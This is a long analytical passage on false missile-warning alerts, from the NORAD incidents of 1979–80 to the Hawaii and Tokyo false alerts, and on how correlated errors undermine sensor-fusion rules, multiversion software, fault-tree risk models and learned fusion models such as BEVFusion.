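| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data was wrong. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, put the time at two to three minutes. The staff reached this conclusion because the satellites and radars had detected no missiles, the numbers on the screens did not change as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different data.

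The empty sensor feeds were probably the most important of these clues, since the other two depended on the fault being random. If the chip had sent every post the same plausible number, the posts would have agreed, much as they did in November 1979, when the false attack followed a realistic pattern. In both incidents, officers could check the computer's output against sensor data that had not passed through the faulty part of the system.

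The incident continued even after the staff knew the data was false. More false numbers appeared while they searched for the source, and Hart and Goldwater noted "an air of confusion". The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but calling it prompted the Pacific Command's needless take-off. A NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), adds that the Atlantic Command mistakenly reported signs of submarine missiles during the conference. At a time of higher tension, someone could have taken that report for independent confirmation of an attack.

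Hart and Goldwater also questioned whether the officers, who had recognized the bad data, could have handled a real attack that began while they were busy explaining it. A history of computer faults makes it easier to dismiss the next strange display, which is the right response almost every time. Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause a real alarm to be ignored.

After June 3, NORAD installed software to catch the error if it happened again, then ran its computers in the same configuration to try to find the cause. On June 6 the fault returned, and the new software did not immediately identify it. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six, and the alternate command post's showed 2,020. Bomber crews started their engines again. This time NORAD quickly reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert was over in 17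 minutes.

The June 6 incident appears to have led only to a display conference, and GAO seems to be mistaken in listing it as another threat assessment conference. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says the incident stayed below that level, and Budura's timeline shows only a display conference lasting about two minutes.

Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip. Several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again in tests, and investigators never fully reproduced the failure. The chip is still the best explanation because it accounts for the random 2s.

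The more useful fixes did not depend on knowing why the chip had failed:

- NORAD changed the line-check messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings with the numbers set to zero.
- It added a display of its outgoing messages, and an alarm that sounds when a real warning goes out.
- It added a cyclic redundancy check, a short code calculated from each message that lets the receiver detect whether the contents have changed on the way.
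- The command posts kept a voice line open at all times so they could compare screens.

The rules for responding also changed. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, but under the new rules the officer would usually compare direct sensor data with NORAD's data first. The Joint Chiefs told commands not to move forces in response to computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed them. These checks take a little longer, which matters when bombers have only minutes to escape. They also work only if officers can still see the separate feeds, and learned fusion could remove that access.

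These changes dealt with the faults of 1979 and 1980 but did not end false warnings. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) reported that "the false events have not stopped" and that NORAD's computers and those of other commands still processed data differently.

### Errors in combining readings and sending alerts

A system can also issue a false alert when each sensor is accurate and every message arrives intact. On January 5, 2018, Japan's earthquake warning system warned people around Tokyo of strong shaking. Two small earthquakes had occurred at almost the same time, one off the Pacific coast and one on the other side of the country. The system treated the readings as coming from one much larger earthquake. The error became obvious when the strong shaking did not arrive.

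This mistake could not have happened with one seismometer. To combine readings, a system first has to group them by event, and if it groups them wrongly, more correct readings can make the answer worse. A similar failure occurred in March 1980, when the computer matched a simulated target with a real object.

In December 2025 the American earthquake warning system, ShakeAlert, sent phones in Nevada and California a warning of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City. The US Geological Survey cancelled the alert after confirming that there had been no such earthquake. False earthquake alerts are easier to expose than false missile alerts because people can usually tell within a minute or so whether the ground has shaken.

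On January 13, 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The warning system had detected nothing, and the computers were working. The recorded message for the drill included the word "exercise", but also the phrase "this is not a drill". Officials knew within minutes that there was no missile, but they took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones because they had not prepared a message for cancelling a false alert. The agency later required two people to approve any alert.

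An expert quoted in Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* did not consider the Hawaii alert the most dangerous kind of false alarm, because it never reached the military chain of command. But it was worse for the public than the other false alarms, because people in Hawaii had only their phones, while the officers who saw the false missiles in 1980 could check a second display.

### How close these alerts came to war

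Hart and Goldwater thought that the alerts of June 1980 had brought the United States nowhere near nuclear war. The electronics had produced false information, but "the human part correctly evaluated it" and prevented anything irrevocable. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, a State Department memo, Bartholomew (1980) compared the computer to a burglar alarm because it plays no direct part in the decision to retaliate. After the November 1979 alert, Brown had similarly told Carter that the system corrects errors before they cascade dangerously.

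Officials were less comfortable in private. After the third incident in two weeks, Brown wrote that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers and called the situation "very serious". The day after the June 3 alert, Brzezinski told Carter in *Missile Warning Incident* that the alert's "mysteries" and earlier incidents had disturbed the Defense Department enough for it to order a major review. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom argued for an outside commission because the Joint Chiefs and Strategic Air Command "cannot be left to review the problems alone". He also had political reasons, including the hope of defusing public criticism.

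False alerts also caused alarm at the State Department and in Moscow, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote in November 1979 that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that officials handled them with disturbing complacency. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told Carter that the November alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials suspected that Moscow was exploiting the incident to turn NATO allies against new nuclear weapons in Europe. That may have been part of the motive, but a Soviet leader also had good reason to worry about false alarms in the American system.

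The most dramatic story from this period comes from Robert Gates, a later defense secretary. He recounted that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Odom called again to say it was a false alarm one minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to November 9, 1979, but that alert began shortly before nine in the morning in Washington. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates the call to June 3, 1980, which fits a three o'clock call but not the exercise tapes. Gates was also retelling what Brzezinski had said. The call may well have happened, but its details shouldn't carry much weight in judging how close either alert came to war.

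The Archive also summarizes a stronger objection to the official view from Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied these incidents. He suggests that if a false alert had coincided with Soviet missile tests or come at a time of high tension, officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. He also thinks that by blaming a chip or a tape, officials avoided asking why the system's design let such a small fault get so far. Bruce Blair, the former missile officer whose launch schedule appears earlier, worried that plans for launching while under attack had weakened the requirement to confirm an attack first.

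Both sides seem right about different things. A launch was very unlikely on June 3, 1980, because the sensors had detected no missiles, the officers knew it, and nobody had opened a missile attack conference. But we can't infer much from one harmless outcome about how often people would catch such an error if it came during a crisis, looked realistic and left less time. The November 1979 false alert lacked two of the three clues that helped in June 1980.

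The 1983 case is more worrying than either, because the sensor was wrong and the decision depended heavily on one officer's judgment. Forden writes that in 1995 Russia was poised for a few moments to launch a full-scale attack, but also that its warning system was probably working perfectly and showing no attack. If the system was working and showed no attack, Russia was probably not that close to launching one.

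### What is missing from the record

We know about these cases because someone leaked them, talked to reporters or declassified the documents, so they are not a random sample of false alerts. Most come from the small number of conferences, out of thousands, that reached senior officials. Brown told Carter that the Pentagon should be "brutally honest internally" but fix the problems "with a minimum of publicity".

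The American record is still growing. The public did not know about the six-second incident of May 28, 1980, until the National Security Archive's 2012 release. Odom's memo on the 1978 computer error came out in 2013, and the Archive published more of his papers in *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Another memo on the June alerts, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), became public only in January 2025, with the passage on the new warning procedures still removed.

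Much less information is available from the Soviet side. The account of 1983 relies heavily on press interviews with Petrov, and Forden could not establish whether the glare had completely surprised the system's designers. What Yeltsin saw in 1995 is inferred from where the satellites were pointed. Nobody outside Russia can say how many other alarms its officers dismissed, or how they did it.

This makes it risky to conclude from a count of the known cases that, for example, computer faults are more common than misleading sensor readings. It is also risky to conclude that people always catch the error, because if a false alert had led to a nuclear war, the records of it would probably not have survived.

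## What a second sensor adds, and how shared causes cancel it

Officers dismissed many of the known false alerts because a second source did not support the alarm. In June 1980, for example, the screens showed missiles that neither the satellites nor the radars had detected. How much a second source helps depends on the rule for combining the two and, even more, on whether the same fault or circumstance can make both wrong.

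### Any, all or some

Under the simplest fusion rules, a system sounds the alarm if any sensor fires, if all of them fire, or if at least k out of n fire. The table below compares these rules for sensors that each have a hit rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. It assumes that the sensors err independently, meaning that an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by another. The chance that two given sensors both raise a false alarm is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

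| Rule | Hit rate | False alarms per million event-free observations | Alarm credibility if one observation in a million contains an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 95% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Either of two | 99.75% | 1,999 | 0.05% |
| Both of two | 90% | 1 | 47% |
| Any of three | 99.99% | 2,997 | 0.03% |
| Two of three | 99.3% | 3 | 25% |
| All three | 86% | 0.001 | 99.9% |

A system that sounds when any sensor fires catches nearly every event, but it also sounds for every sensor's false alarms. Requiring every sensor to fire almost eliminates false alarms, but one failed sensor can keep the alarm from sounding at all. Requiring two of three sensors to fire gives fewer missed events and fewer false alarms than a single sensor because it uses more evidence.

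In theory, adding sensors keeps improving detection. Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win (2008), in *Data Fusion Trees for Detection*, showed that with independent sensors and a fixed limit on false alarms, the chance of missing an event falls exponentially as the number of sensors grows. This can hold even if the sensors report through intermediate stations that each pass on only a yes or a no, provided the chain of stations stays short.

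### What a small correlation does

Real sensors are rarely independent. *Correlation*, written r, measures how far two sensors' errors go together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors that always coincide. If two sensors each have a false-alarm rate of f, the probability that both fire falsely is

f² + r × f × (1 − f)

The f² term is coincidence, and the rest is the excess from shared causes. With f at 0.001 and r at 0.1, the total is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the figure for independent sensors. The credibility of an alarm from both sensors drops from 47 percent to 0.9 percent. The second sensor makes the evidence only about nine times stronger, compared with about 950 times if the sensors were independent.

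Once one of these sensors has fired falsely, the other has about a 10 percent chance of doing the same, almost entirely because of the correlation between them. Cutting each sensor's false-alarm rate tenfold would therefore cut joint false alarms only about tenfold if r stayed at 0.1, compared with a hundredfold if the sensors were independent.

The same thing happens when we count alarms over time. Suppose two warning channels each have one five-minute false alarm a year. The alarms overlap if one starts within five minutes of the other, which gives a ten-minute window in a year of 525,600 minutes. They would overlap by chance about once in 50,000 years. But if 1 percent of each channel's alarms come from a *common cause*, a single fault or circumstance that makes several channels err together, both channels give a false alarm at the same time about once a century.

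With a third channel, false alarms on all three would overlap by chance only about once in four billion years, but a shared cause would still set off all three once a century. So when someone says that a false alarm would need three separate systems to fail at once, it is useful to ask what the systems have in common.

### Weighing unequal sensors

Counting rules give each sensor one vote, although some sensors deserve more weight than others. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best rule for combining independent yes-or-no decisions. Each sensor contributes to a total score:

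- A sensor that fires adds ln(hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate).
- A sensor that stays silent adds ln((1 − hit rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)), which is negative for any useful sensor.

The system adds the logarithms of the sensors' likelihood ratios and sounds the alarm if the total exceeds the logarithm of the required likelihood ratio, which depends on the base rate and on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed event. This is Bayes' rule with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

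For the sensors in the table, an alarm adds 6.9 points and silence subtracts 3.0. A weaker sensor, with a hit rate of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, would add only 2.6 points or subtract 1.2. If one good sensor fires and an equally good one does not, the total is 3.9, a likelihood ratio of about 48, compared with 950 for the alarm alone. The silence of a sensor that should have fired is strong evidence against a real event, and the officers of June 1980 were right to rely on it. *Accuracy and Decision Time for Sequential Decision Aggregation* (2010) reviews Varshney's result that the best rule for identical sensors reduces to "k out of n".

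According to *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), the rule requires each sensor's error rates, the base rate and how serious each kind of error is. Designers can do without the last two by setting a maximum false-alarm rate and maximizing the hit rate within that limit, but they still need the error rates. In missile warning, test launches give some idea of the hit rate, but no one has measured it in a real attack.

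The rule is also the best only among methods that combine yes-or-no decisions. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* that reducing a reading to a yes or a no discards information, such as how far the reading was above the threshold. A system that receives the readings themselves can do better, which is part of the case for learned fusion. They also warn that a centre that collects every sensor's report becomes a single point of failure. A fault there can act as a common cause even if the sensors share nothing else.

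Drakopoulos and Lee (1991) and Kam and colleagues (1992) extended the rule to sensors whose errors are correlated. Both versions use correlation coefficients to adjust the score, according to the summary of the field in *Decentralized Detection with Many Sensors* (Sanjari, Saldi and colleagues, 2025). *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* (Zhang, Theagarajan and colleagues, 2018) shows that the adjustment adds terms to the score for particular combinations of sensors firing together.

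In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.1, Chair and Varshney's uncorrected rule gives two simultaneous alarms 13.7 points, but the correct score is 9.1. The rule therefore overstates the evidence about a hundredfold when both sensors agree and the officers have most reason to believe them.

Knowing the correlation of every pair isn't enough either to tell how often a larger group of sensors will fire falsely together. Three sensors with a correlation of 0.1 between each pair might do so once in 10,000 observations or almost never, depending on whether one cause affects all three or separate causes affect each pair. Kam and colleagues therefore needed coefficients for larger groups as well as pairs. In general, ten sensors require 1,023 weights, of which 1,013 describe combinations of sensors. Zhang and colleagues note that the joint statistics are usually unavailable in advance. Collecting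 them would probably be impossible for false alarms that coincide once a century.

### Why ordinary readings can hide the problem

An engineer could test two sensors for dependence by measuring the correlation between their readings in normal operation, but a low correlation is only weak evidence that they are independent.

Suppose each sensor produces a score with bell-shaped noise and fires when the score reaches about 3.1 standard deviations above the average, which happens in 1 of every 1,000 event-free observations. The scores are independent, except that once in 10,000 observations a shared disturbance raises both by six standard deviations. The correlation between the scores is about 0.004, which an engineer with 10,000 pairs of readings couldn't distinguish from zero. But nearly every disturbance sets off both sensors, so they fire falsely together about once in 10,000 observations,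 as often as in the earlier example.

The correlation is low because it mostly reflects ordinary readings, which vastly outnumber the extreme ones. False alarms come from the extreme readings in the tail, where the sensors may behave quite differently. Statisticians often model dependence with a *copula*, a formula for how several quantities vary together, whatever their individual distributions. The common Gaussian copula, based on the bell curve, treats readings as nearly independent once they are extreme enough, even if they are strongly correlated overall. Zhang and colleagues warn that it performs poorly on data with heavy tails.

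Their own method builds a model of the dependence between sensors from pairs, using a suitable formula for each pair. It is more flexible, but it needs plenty of data and assumes that the relationship between the sensors doesn't change over time. Neither condition is easy to meet for a rare disturbance.

### Programs that failed together

One way to try to avoid common causes is to have separate teams build each channel. Some engineers had proposed doing this with software, by running several independently written programs side by side and taking a majority vote, on the theory that separate programmers would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*.

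Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor, a simplified missile-defence task. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed about 700 times in a million. But more than one version failed on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Some of the programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the geometry. In other cases, different mistakes caused failures on the same inputs.

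Voting still helped. Based on the published counts, a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would fail about 37 times in a million, one-nineteenth as often as the average single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once in a million, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

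Defenders of the technique, notably Algirdas Avižienis and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the experiment did not represent serious engineering, because a real project would use professionals, stricter development rules and more testing. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never concluded that the technique was useless. Their reply seems right. Better engineering might well have reduced the shared failures, but the critics would need evidence that it reduces them to the level expected if failures were independent.

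Theory also gives a reason to expect shared failures. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had pointed out that even programmers who never communicate will tend to fail on the same inputs if some inputs are harder than others. If 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else, each program fails once in 1,000 inputs. Two programs fail together once in 10,000 inputs, rather than the once in a million expected if their failures were independent. These figures match those for the two sensors with a correlation of 0.1, although here no programmer copied another and the programs shared no components.

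### Why missile warning uses heat and radar

Dual phenomenology is an attempt to choose sensors that are prone to error in different cases. Sunlight reflected from clouds can look like a rocket plume to an infrared satellite, as it did in 1983, but it doesn't produce a missile's track on radar. The rising Moon returned a radar echo in 1960, but it has no rocket plume for an infrared satellite to detect.

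Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a report for the RAND research organisation, points out that requiring two types of sensor screens out false alarms that come from only one type. It does not prevent errors that arise outside the sensors, such as the one caused by a faulty chip in June 1980. If officers had seen only the processed result that day, the requirement would not have protected against the error. The sensor channels therefore have to stay separate until they reach the person who compares them.

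Barrett's other gap is a real missile launch, which satellites and radars could both correctly report. More countries now have ballistic missiles, and the United States has considered putting conventional warheads on missiles that once carried nuclear ones. The sensors might show a single missile heading somewhere other than Russia, but Russian leaders could still suspect a trick, such as a nuclear explosion high above Russia to disable its electronics. Agreement between the sensors would make the missile's existence more certain, but not its purpose.

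Waiting for the second sensor also delays the decision. Marsh estimated that confirmation would come three to seven minutes after the first report. That still left the president at least 13 minutes to decide if the missile came from Soviet territory, but only zero to two and a half minutes if it came from a submarine and had a 12-minute flight. A president who insisted on both sensors might therefore lose the chance to respond before impact.

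### How a crisis gets a vote

NORAD also had a third source, strategic intelligence, which is a general assessment of how likely an attack is, based on things like political tension and military preparations. According to Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD gave this assessment the same weight as satellites and ground radars, and positive indications from any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence report. Blair was describing Cold War practice, which may have changed since.

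In calm times, intelligence gives no sign of an attack, so a high-confidence report requires both types of sensor to detect one. In a crisis, intelligence counts as one of the two required signs, so a single sensor is enough. In effect, the rule changes from "both sensors" to "either sensor", although the written rule stays the same. For the two channels that each have one five-minute false alarm a year, false high-confidence reports would go from once in 50,000 years to twice a year.

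An alarm deserves more weight in a crisis, but it is easy to count the crisis twice. Suppose a crisis raises the chance of attack in a given observation from one in a million to one in 10,000, and one sensor from the table fires. The alarm is then about 9 percent likely to be real. Suppose also that NORAD counts the crisis as a second vote and reports high confidence, which in normal times means that two types of sensor agree. A president who assumed that two sensors had agreed, and then also allowed for the crisis, would put the chance of a real attack at 99 percent.

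Equal votes also give intelligence too much weight. In this example, the crisis makes an attack 100 times more likely, while a sensor's alarm makes it about 950 times more likely. The intelligence also isn't independent of the sensors, because a crisis can make false alarms more frequent.

NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack, so a crisis and a broken sensor could together count as the two required signs of attack even if no sensor had detected a missile. Barrett imagines a similar situation in Russia, where a satellite reports flares near American missile fields and then stops transmitting after space debris hits it. The operators don't know whether the flares were missiles, a fire at a gas facility or sunlight on clouds, and the loss of signal looks like sabotage.

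Russia's rules seem to include a partial safeguard. Barrett and colleagues cite an account, in a book edited by the analyst Pavel Podvig, that radars alone can trigger an attack signal in a crisis, but that the criteria may then be somewhat stricter and the tracking time longer. This is a sensible way to use a single type of sensor, if there is time for the longer tracking.

### Models of overlapping alarms

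Two models from the 1980s reached very different conclusions about how often false alarms could lead to war, mainly because they assumed different rules for combining evidence.

In the launch-on-warning model of Wallace and colleagues, one alarm could be enough to trigger a launch if officers failed to resolve it in time. Barrett and colleagues adapted this approach and give the chance that an alarm is still unresolved when time runs out as e^(−w/y), where w is the time available and y is the average time taken to resolve an alarm. Their typical value for y is three and a half minutes.

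American leaders launching on warning are estimated to have about 20 minutes for missiles from Russian territory and a little over three minutes for missiles from submarines. The chance that an alarm is still unresolved when that time runs out is then 0.3 percent for missiles from Russian territory and 40 percent for submarine missiles. At the 1979 rate, NORAD would hold about six conferences on possible threats in a 30-day crisis. Two or three would still be unresolved at the deadline if all of them concerned submarine missiles, compared with an expected 0.02 if all concerned missiles from Russian territory.

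Marsh criticized an earlier study by Sennott and Crissey for assuming that retaliation follows automatically when time runs out. A president can decide to wait. The objection is fair because the formula gives the chance that leaders face a decision while an alarm is unresolved, not the chance that they launch.

Marsh's own model required false alarms from both satellites and radars. Marsh used the six threat assessment conferences to estimate a rate of one false alarm a year. For missiles with a 30-minute flight, the model allowed three minutes to carry out a launch order, so a second false alarm would have to start within 27 minutes of the first. If the false alarms were independent, that would happen about once in 19,467 years. If one sensor were enough, the president could face a decision about once a year. Marsh concluded that the United States would probably never launch by accident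 if it kept requiring both.

Marsh considered 19,467 years a cautious figure. The calculation included pairs of alarms from the same type of sensor, which wouldn't meet the requirement. The two sensors would also have to agree roughly on where the missiles came from and where they would land. These conditions make coincidences less likely, but they don't help much against a common cause that produces matching errors.

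The result depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. If even 1 in 100 false alarms affected both types of sensor, the wait for such an alarm would be about a century. For shared causes to matter less than coincidence, they would have to account for fewer than about 1 in 19,000 alarms, and six alarms are too few to show that. At least two of the six, in November 1979 and June 1980, began in NORAD's central equipment rather than in a sensor. Marsh wrote that the sensor sites had no indication of a launch in any of the six cases, but this doesn't fit October 1979, when a radar reported a missile, or March 1980, when the missiles were real.

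### A fault tree for accidental war

Barrett and colleagues started from the number of conferences that NORAD actually held, so they didn't have to calculate how often sensors err together. They then used a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of events that could cause an accident. The model multiplies the rate of the first event by the probabilities of the others when all of them must happen, and adds the events' rates when any one would be enough.

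In the model's main branch, a false alarm leads to a threat assessment conference, which escalates to a missile attack conference, and leaders decide to launch. The model calculates this separately for calm periods and crises. In a crisis, an unresolved display conference can also escalate to the top level. Another branch covers an act of nuclear terrorism that one country mistakes for an attack by the other.

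Because most of the inputs are uncertain, the model draws each one from a range and repeats the calculation 10,000 times. It produced these estimates of the annual probability that the United States or Russia launches because of a false alarm:

| Assumption | Mean | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or crises | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders might launch only in crises | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

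The top of the first range is 350 times the bottom, so we can't really judge from the model whether the danger is large or small. The historical record helps only a little. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without such a war would give statistical grounds for rejecting an annual probability above 8 percent, but the whole range is already below that.

The model's weakest inputs are probably its estimates of the chance that leaders would launch. For calm periods, it relies on one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, in which Russia did not launch. From that case, the statistical formula gives an average launch probability of one in three. The model has no cases for crises, so it treats every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which averages one half. These are reasonable ways to represent ignorance, but they provide almost no information about how leaders behave.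 Someone who thinks a president would launch on only 1 in 100 such alarms in peacetime would cut the calm-period risk by a factor of about 33.

A similar problem affects the chance that a threat assessment becomes a missile attack conference. The model estimates this chance from the number of past threat assessments that didn't escalate, so fewer false alarms mean less evidence that officers stop them from escalating. Reducing false alarms therefore raises the estimated danger of each remaining one, and the estimated total risk falls by less than expected. This is a side effect of the estimation method and doesn't imply that warning systems with fewer false alarms are worse.

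The model also uses American conference counts from 1977 to 1983 for both countries and for the following decades. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect their estimates for crises and nuclear terrorism are too high. But the model also leaves out many ways for the system to fail. Hellman warns in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that methods from nuclear power and spaceflight are hard to transfer to nuclear deterrence. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, a later paper by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, covers 14 scenarios, only some of which involve false alarms.

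The fault tree is more useful for comparing policies, because a mistake in the launch probabilities affects both of the estimates being compared. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to resolve an alarm, and the median estimate would fall from 0.9 percent a year to 0.3 percent. If each country secretly took its forces off alert half the time, the estimate would fall to 0.5 percent.

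Common causes also matter in the model's treatment of crises. On the model's assumptions, crises take up less than 0.2 percent of the time but account for about half of the risk. The model also assumes that ordinary kinds of false alarm are no more frequent in a crisis than in calm times. If they were three times as frequent, the risk from crises would roughly triple and the total would double. Podvig (2025) also considers false alarms much more dangerous during a crisis. NORAD's published yearly counts don't show how many occur in one, because they cover seven years in which its forces never went on a crisis alert like that of 1962.

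## What changes when one learned model combines the sensors

NORAD's two-out-of-three rule could mislead a president in a crisis, but an officer could still say which of the three sources had reported an attack. A learned model replaces the written rule with thousands or millions of numbers fitted to examples. It can often extract more information from the same readings, but it may produce a single score that doesn't show which sensors support it.

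Militaries publish little about how their models perform, so the best public measurements come from self-driving cars, many of which combine cameras with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Driving tests can show how fusion fails, but not how often it would fail in missile warning, because cars encounter other vehicles constantly and no warning system has ever encountered a nuclear attack.

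### Where the readings come together

*Artificial Intelligence Applications to and Implications for Nuclear Security* (Evans, 2024) describes a fusion system as having three stages. Sensors produce data. Processors turn the data into features, measurable characteristics such as an object's shape or the peaks in a radiation spectrum. Decision algorithms turn the features into labels, such as "threat". A learned model can combine the sensors at any of these stages.

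If a system combines verdicts, each sensor has its own software that reaches a separate verdict. Evans gives the example of a system that looks for radioactive shipments, in which one program searches the video for an object and another searches for radiation. An engineer can write a rule that requires both programs to detect something, or a model can learn from past cases how much weight to give each verdict. Combining verdicts discards most of the detail in the readings, but the system can record each sensor's verdict for an officer to look up.

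Designs for cars typically combine features instead. Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFusion*, describe how a well-known design called BEVFusion does this:

1. A network called an encoder turns the camera images into features and arranges them on a grid that shows the scene from above.
2. A second encoder does the same with the LiDAR data.
3. The system stacks the two grids, so that each square of ground has features from both sensors.
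4. A shared network processes the stack, partly to correct small misalignments between the grids.
5. The last layers output a list of objects, each with a position and a score.

Up to the third step, an engineer can still separate the cameras' contribution from the LiDAR's. The shared network then blends them and produces no separate result for the cameras. Engineers can rerun the model with one sensor removed, but that shows how the model behaves without the sensor, not what the sensor detected.

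A model can also combine raw data, such as satellite pixels and radar echoes, from the start. This keeps every detail, so the model can in principle find a faint pattern that neither sensor's own software would have reported. This approach also needs the most precise alignment between sensors, and it produces no separate conclusion for each one. The recordings may still exist, but officers with a few minutes to decide can't do much with them.

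### What fusion can gain

A model that receives scores or features can use the strength of each reading. Suppose two independent sensors each produce a score with bell-shaped noise, and each sensor alone has a hit rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. If an alarm requires both scores to cross their own thresholds, the hit rate is 90 percent and the false-alarm rate is one in a million. A model that adds the two scores and applies one threshold to the total can keep the same false-alarm rate and catch 97 percent of events, so it misses about a quarter as many.

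The improvement comes from catching events in which one sensor falls just short of its own threshold. Each sensor's threshold is about 3.1 standard deviations above its event-free average, and the threshold for the total is about 6.7. If one sensor reads 3.0 and the other reads 4.5, the first rule gives no alarm because it needs both sensors to cross their thresholds, but the total of 7.5 is high enough to trigger one under the second rule. When a signal builds gradually, the total can also cross its threshold sooner, which matters a great deal if leaders have only a few minutes. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI in early warning could reduce the danger of war by giving leaders more time to decide and de-escalate.

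A fusion model can also keep working when a sensor fails, whereas an alarm that requires a detection from both sensors never sounds if one is dead. Essl and colleagues trained a variant of BEVFusion on a mixture of examples with both sensors, LiDAR only and cameras only. It scored 0.697 with both sensors and 0.696 without the cameras, on a composite scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well a model finds objects and how accurately it describes them.

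A model that receives data from every sensor may recognize when one is faulty. This would be especially useful in nuclear warning, where technical failures have caused several false alarms, as Agahi points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes a system that scores how reliable each sensor's data is and gives less weight to the less reliable sensor.

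Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) note in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that fusion methods can mask a degraded sensor without identifying which one it is. A car may still drive safely in that state, but a warning system would keep issuing alerts after losing its second source, and its officers might not know. Possenti and colleagues also note that the sensor degradation in public driving datasets comes mostly from bad weather, so models have few examples of hardware, calibration or software faults to learn from.

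The most relevant measured reduction in false alarms comes from a filter that Northrop Grumman developed for the Space Force's infrared satellites. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reported that personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That would mean only five or six real events a month, which seems low for a system that once recorded up to 600 launches a year, so the monthly total and the false-alarm ratio may count different things.

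The filter uses dozens of features of each track, such as its speed and altitude, to classify it as real or false. A proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 tracks found that the filter could remove 80 percent of false tracks without discarding a real event. That would leave 240 false alarms per real event, improving the odds that an alarm is real fivefold and saving officers a lot of time. If real events were as scarce in the study as in daily operation, the study included only about 80, too few to rule out that the filter discards one in 50.

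This result is evidence for machine learning more than for fusion, because the filter works on one type of sensor. Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that operational use would start in 2025. Accounts differ on what happens to a track that the filter rejects. Sodders wrote that the aim was to show operators fewer false events, but John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told the defence news site C4ISRNET that the system would flag a doubtful track and still let an operator decide. Stengel also said that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so better satellites may offset part of the reduction.

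### How one sensor comes to dominate

When the sensors' scores are added, one sensor can trigger the alarm alone. In the example of the two independent sensors, the alarm needs a total of about 6.7, so it sounds if one sensor reads 6.8 and the other reads zero, its average when there is no event. The calculation treats 6.8 as overwhelming evidence because bell-shaped noise almost never gets that high, but readings caused by sunlight on clouds or a faulty chip may not follow a bell curve. A rule requiring both sensors to fire would have blocked this alarm.

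Training can make the imbalance worse. It adjusts the whole network to reduce errors in the final output, often most quickly by strengthening the connections from the most informative sensor. Once the network gets most training examples right using that sensor, few errors remain to push it to use the other one. Training on simulated attacks could easily have this effect, because if the satellite and the radar always agree in the simulations, a model can get every example right while nearly ignoring one of them.

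The original BEVFusion depends heavily on LiDAR. When Essl and colleagues removed the cameras, its composite score fell from 0.70 to 0.54. When they removed the LiDAR instead, the composite score fell to 0.11, and its score on a narrower measure of finding objects fell from 0.67 to 0.01. Another design, UniBEV, scored 0.42 with cameras alone, so the images still contained useful information that BEVFusion hadn't learned to use without LiDAR.

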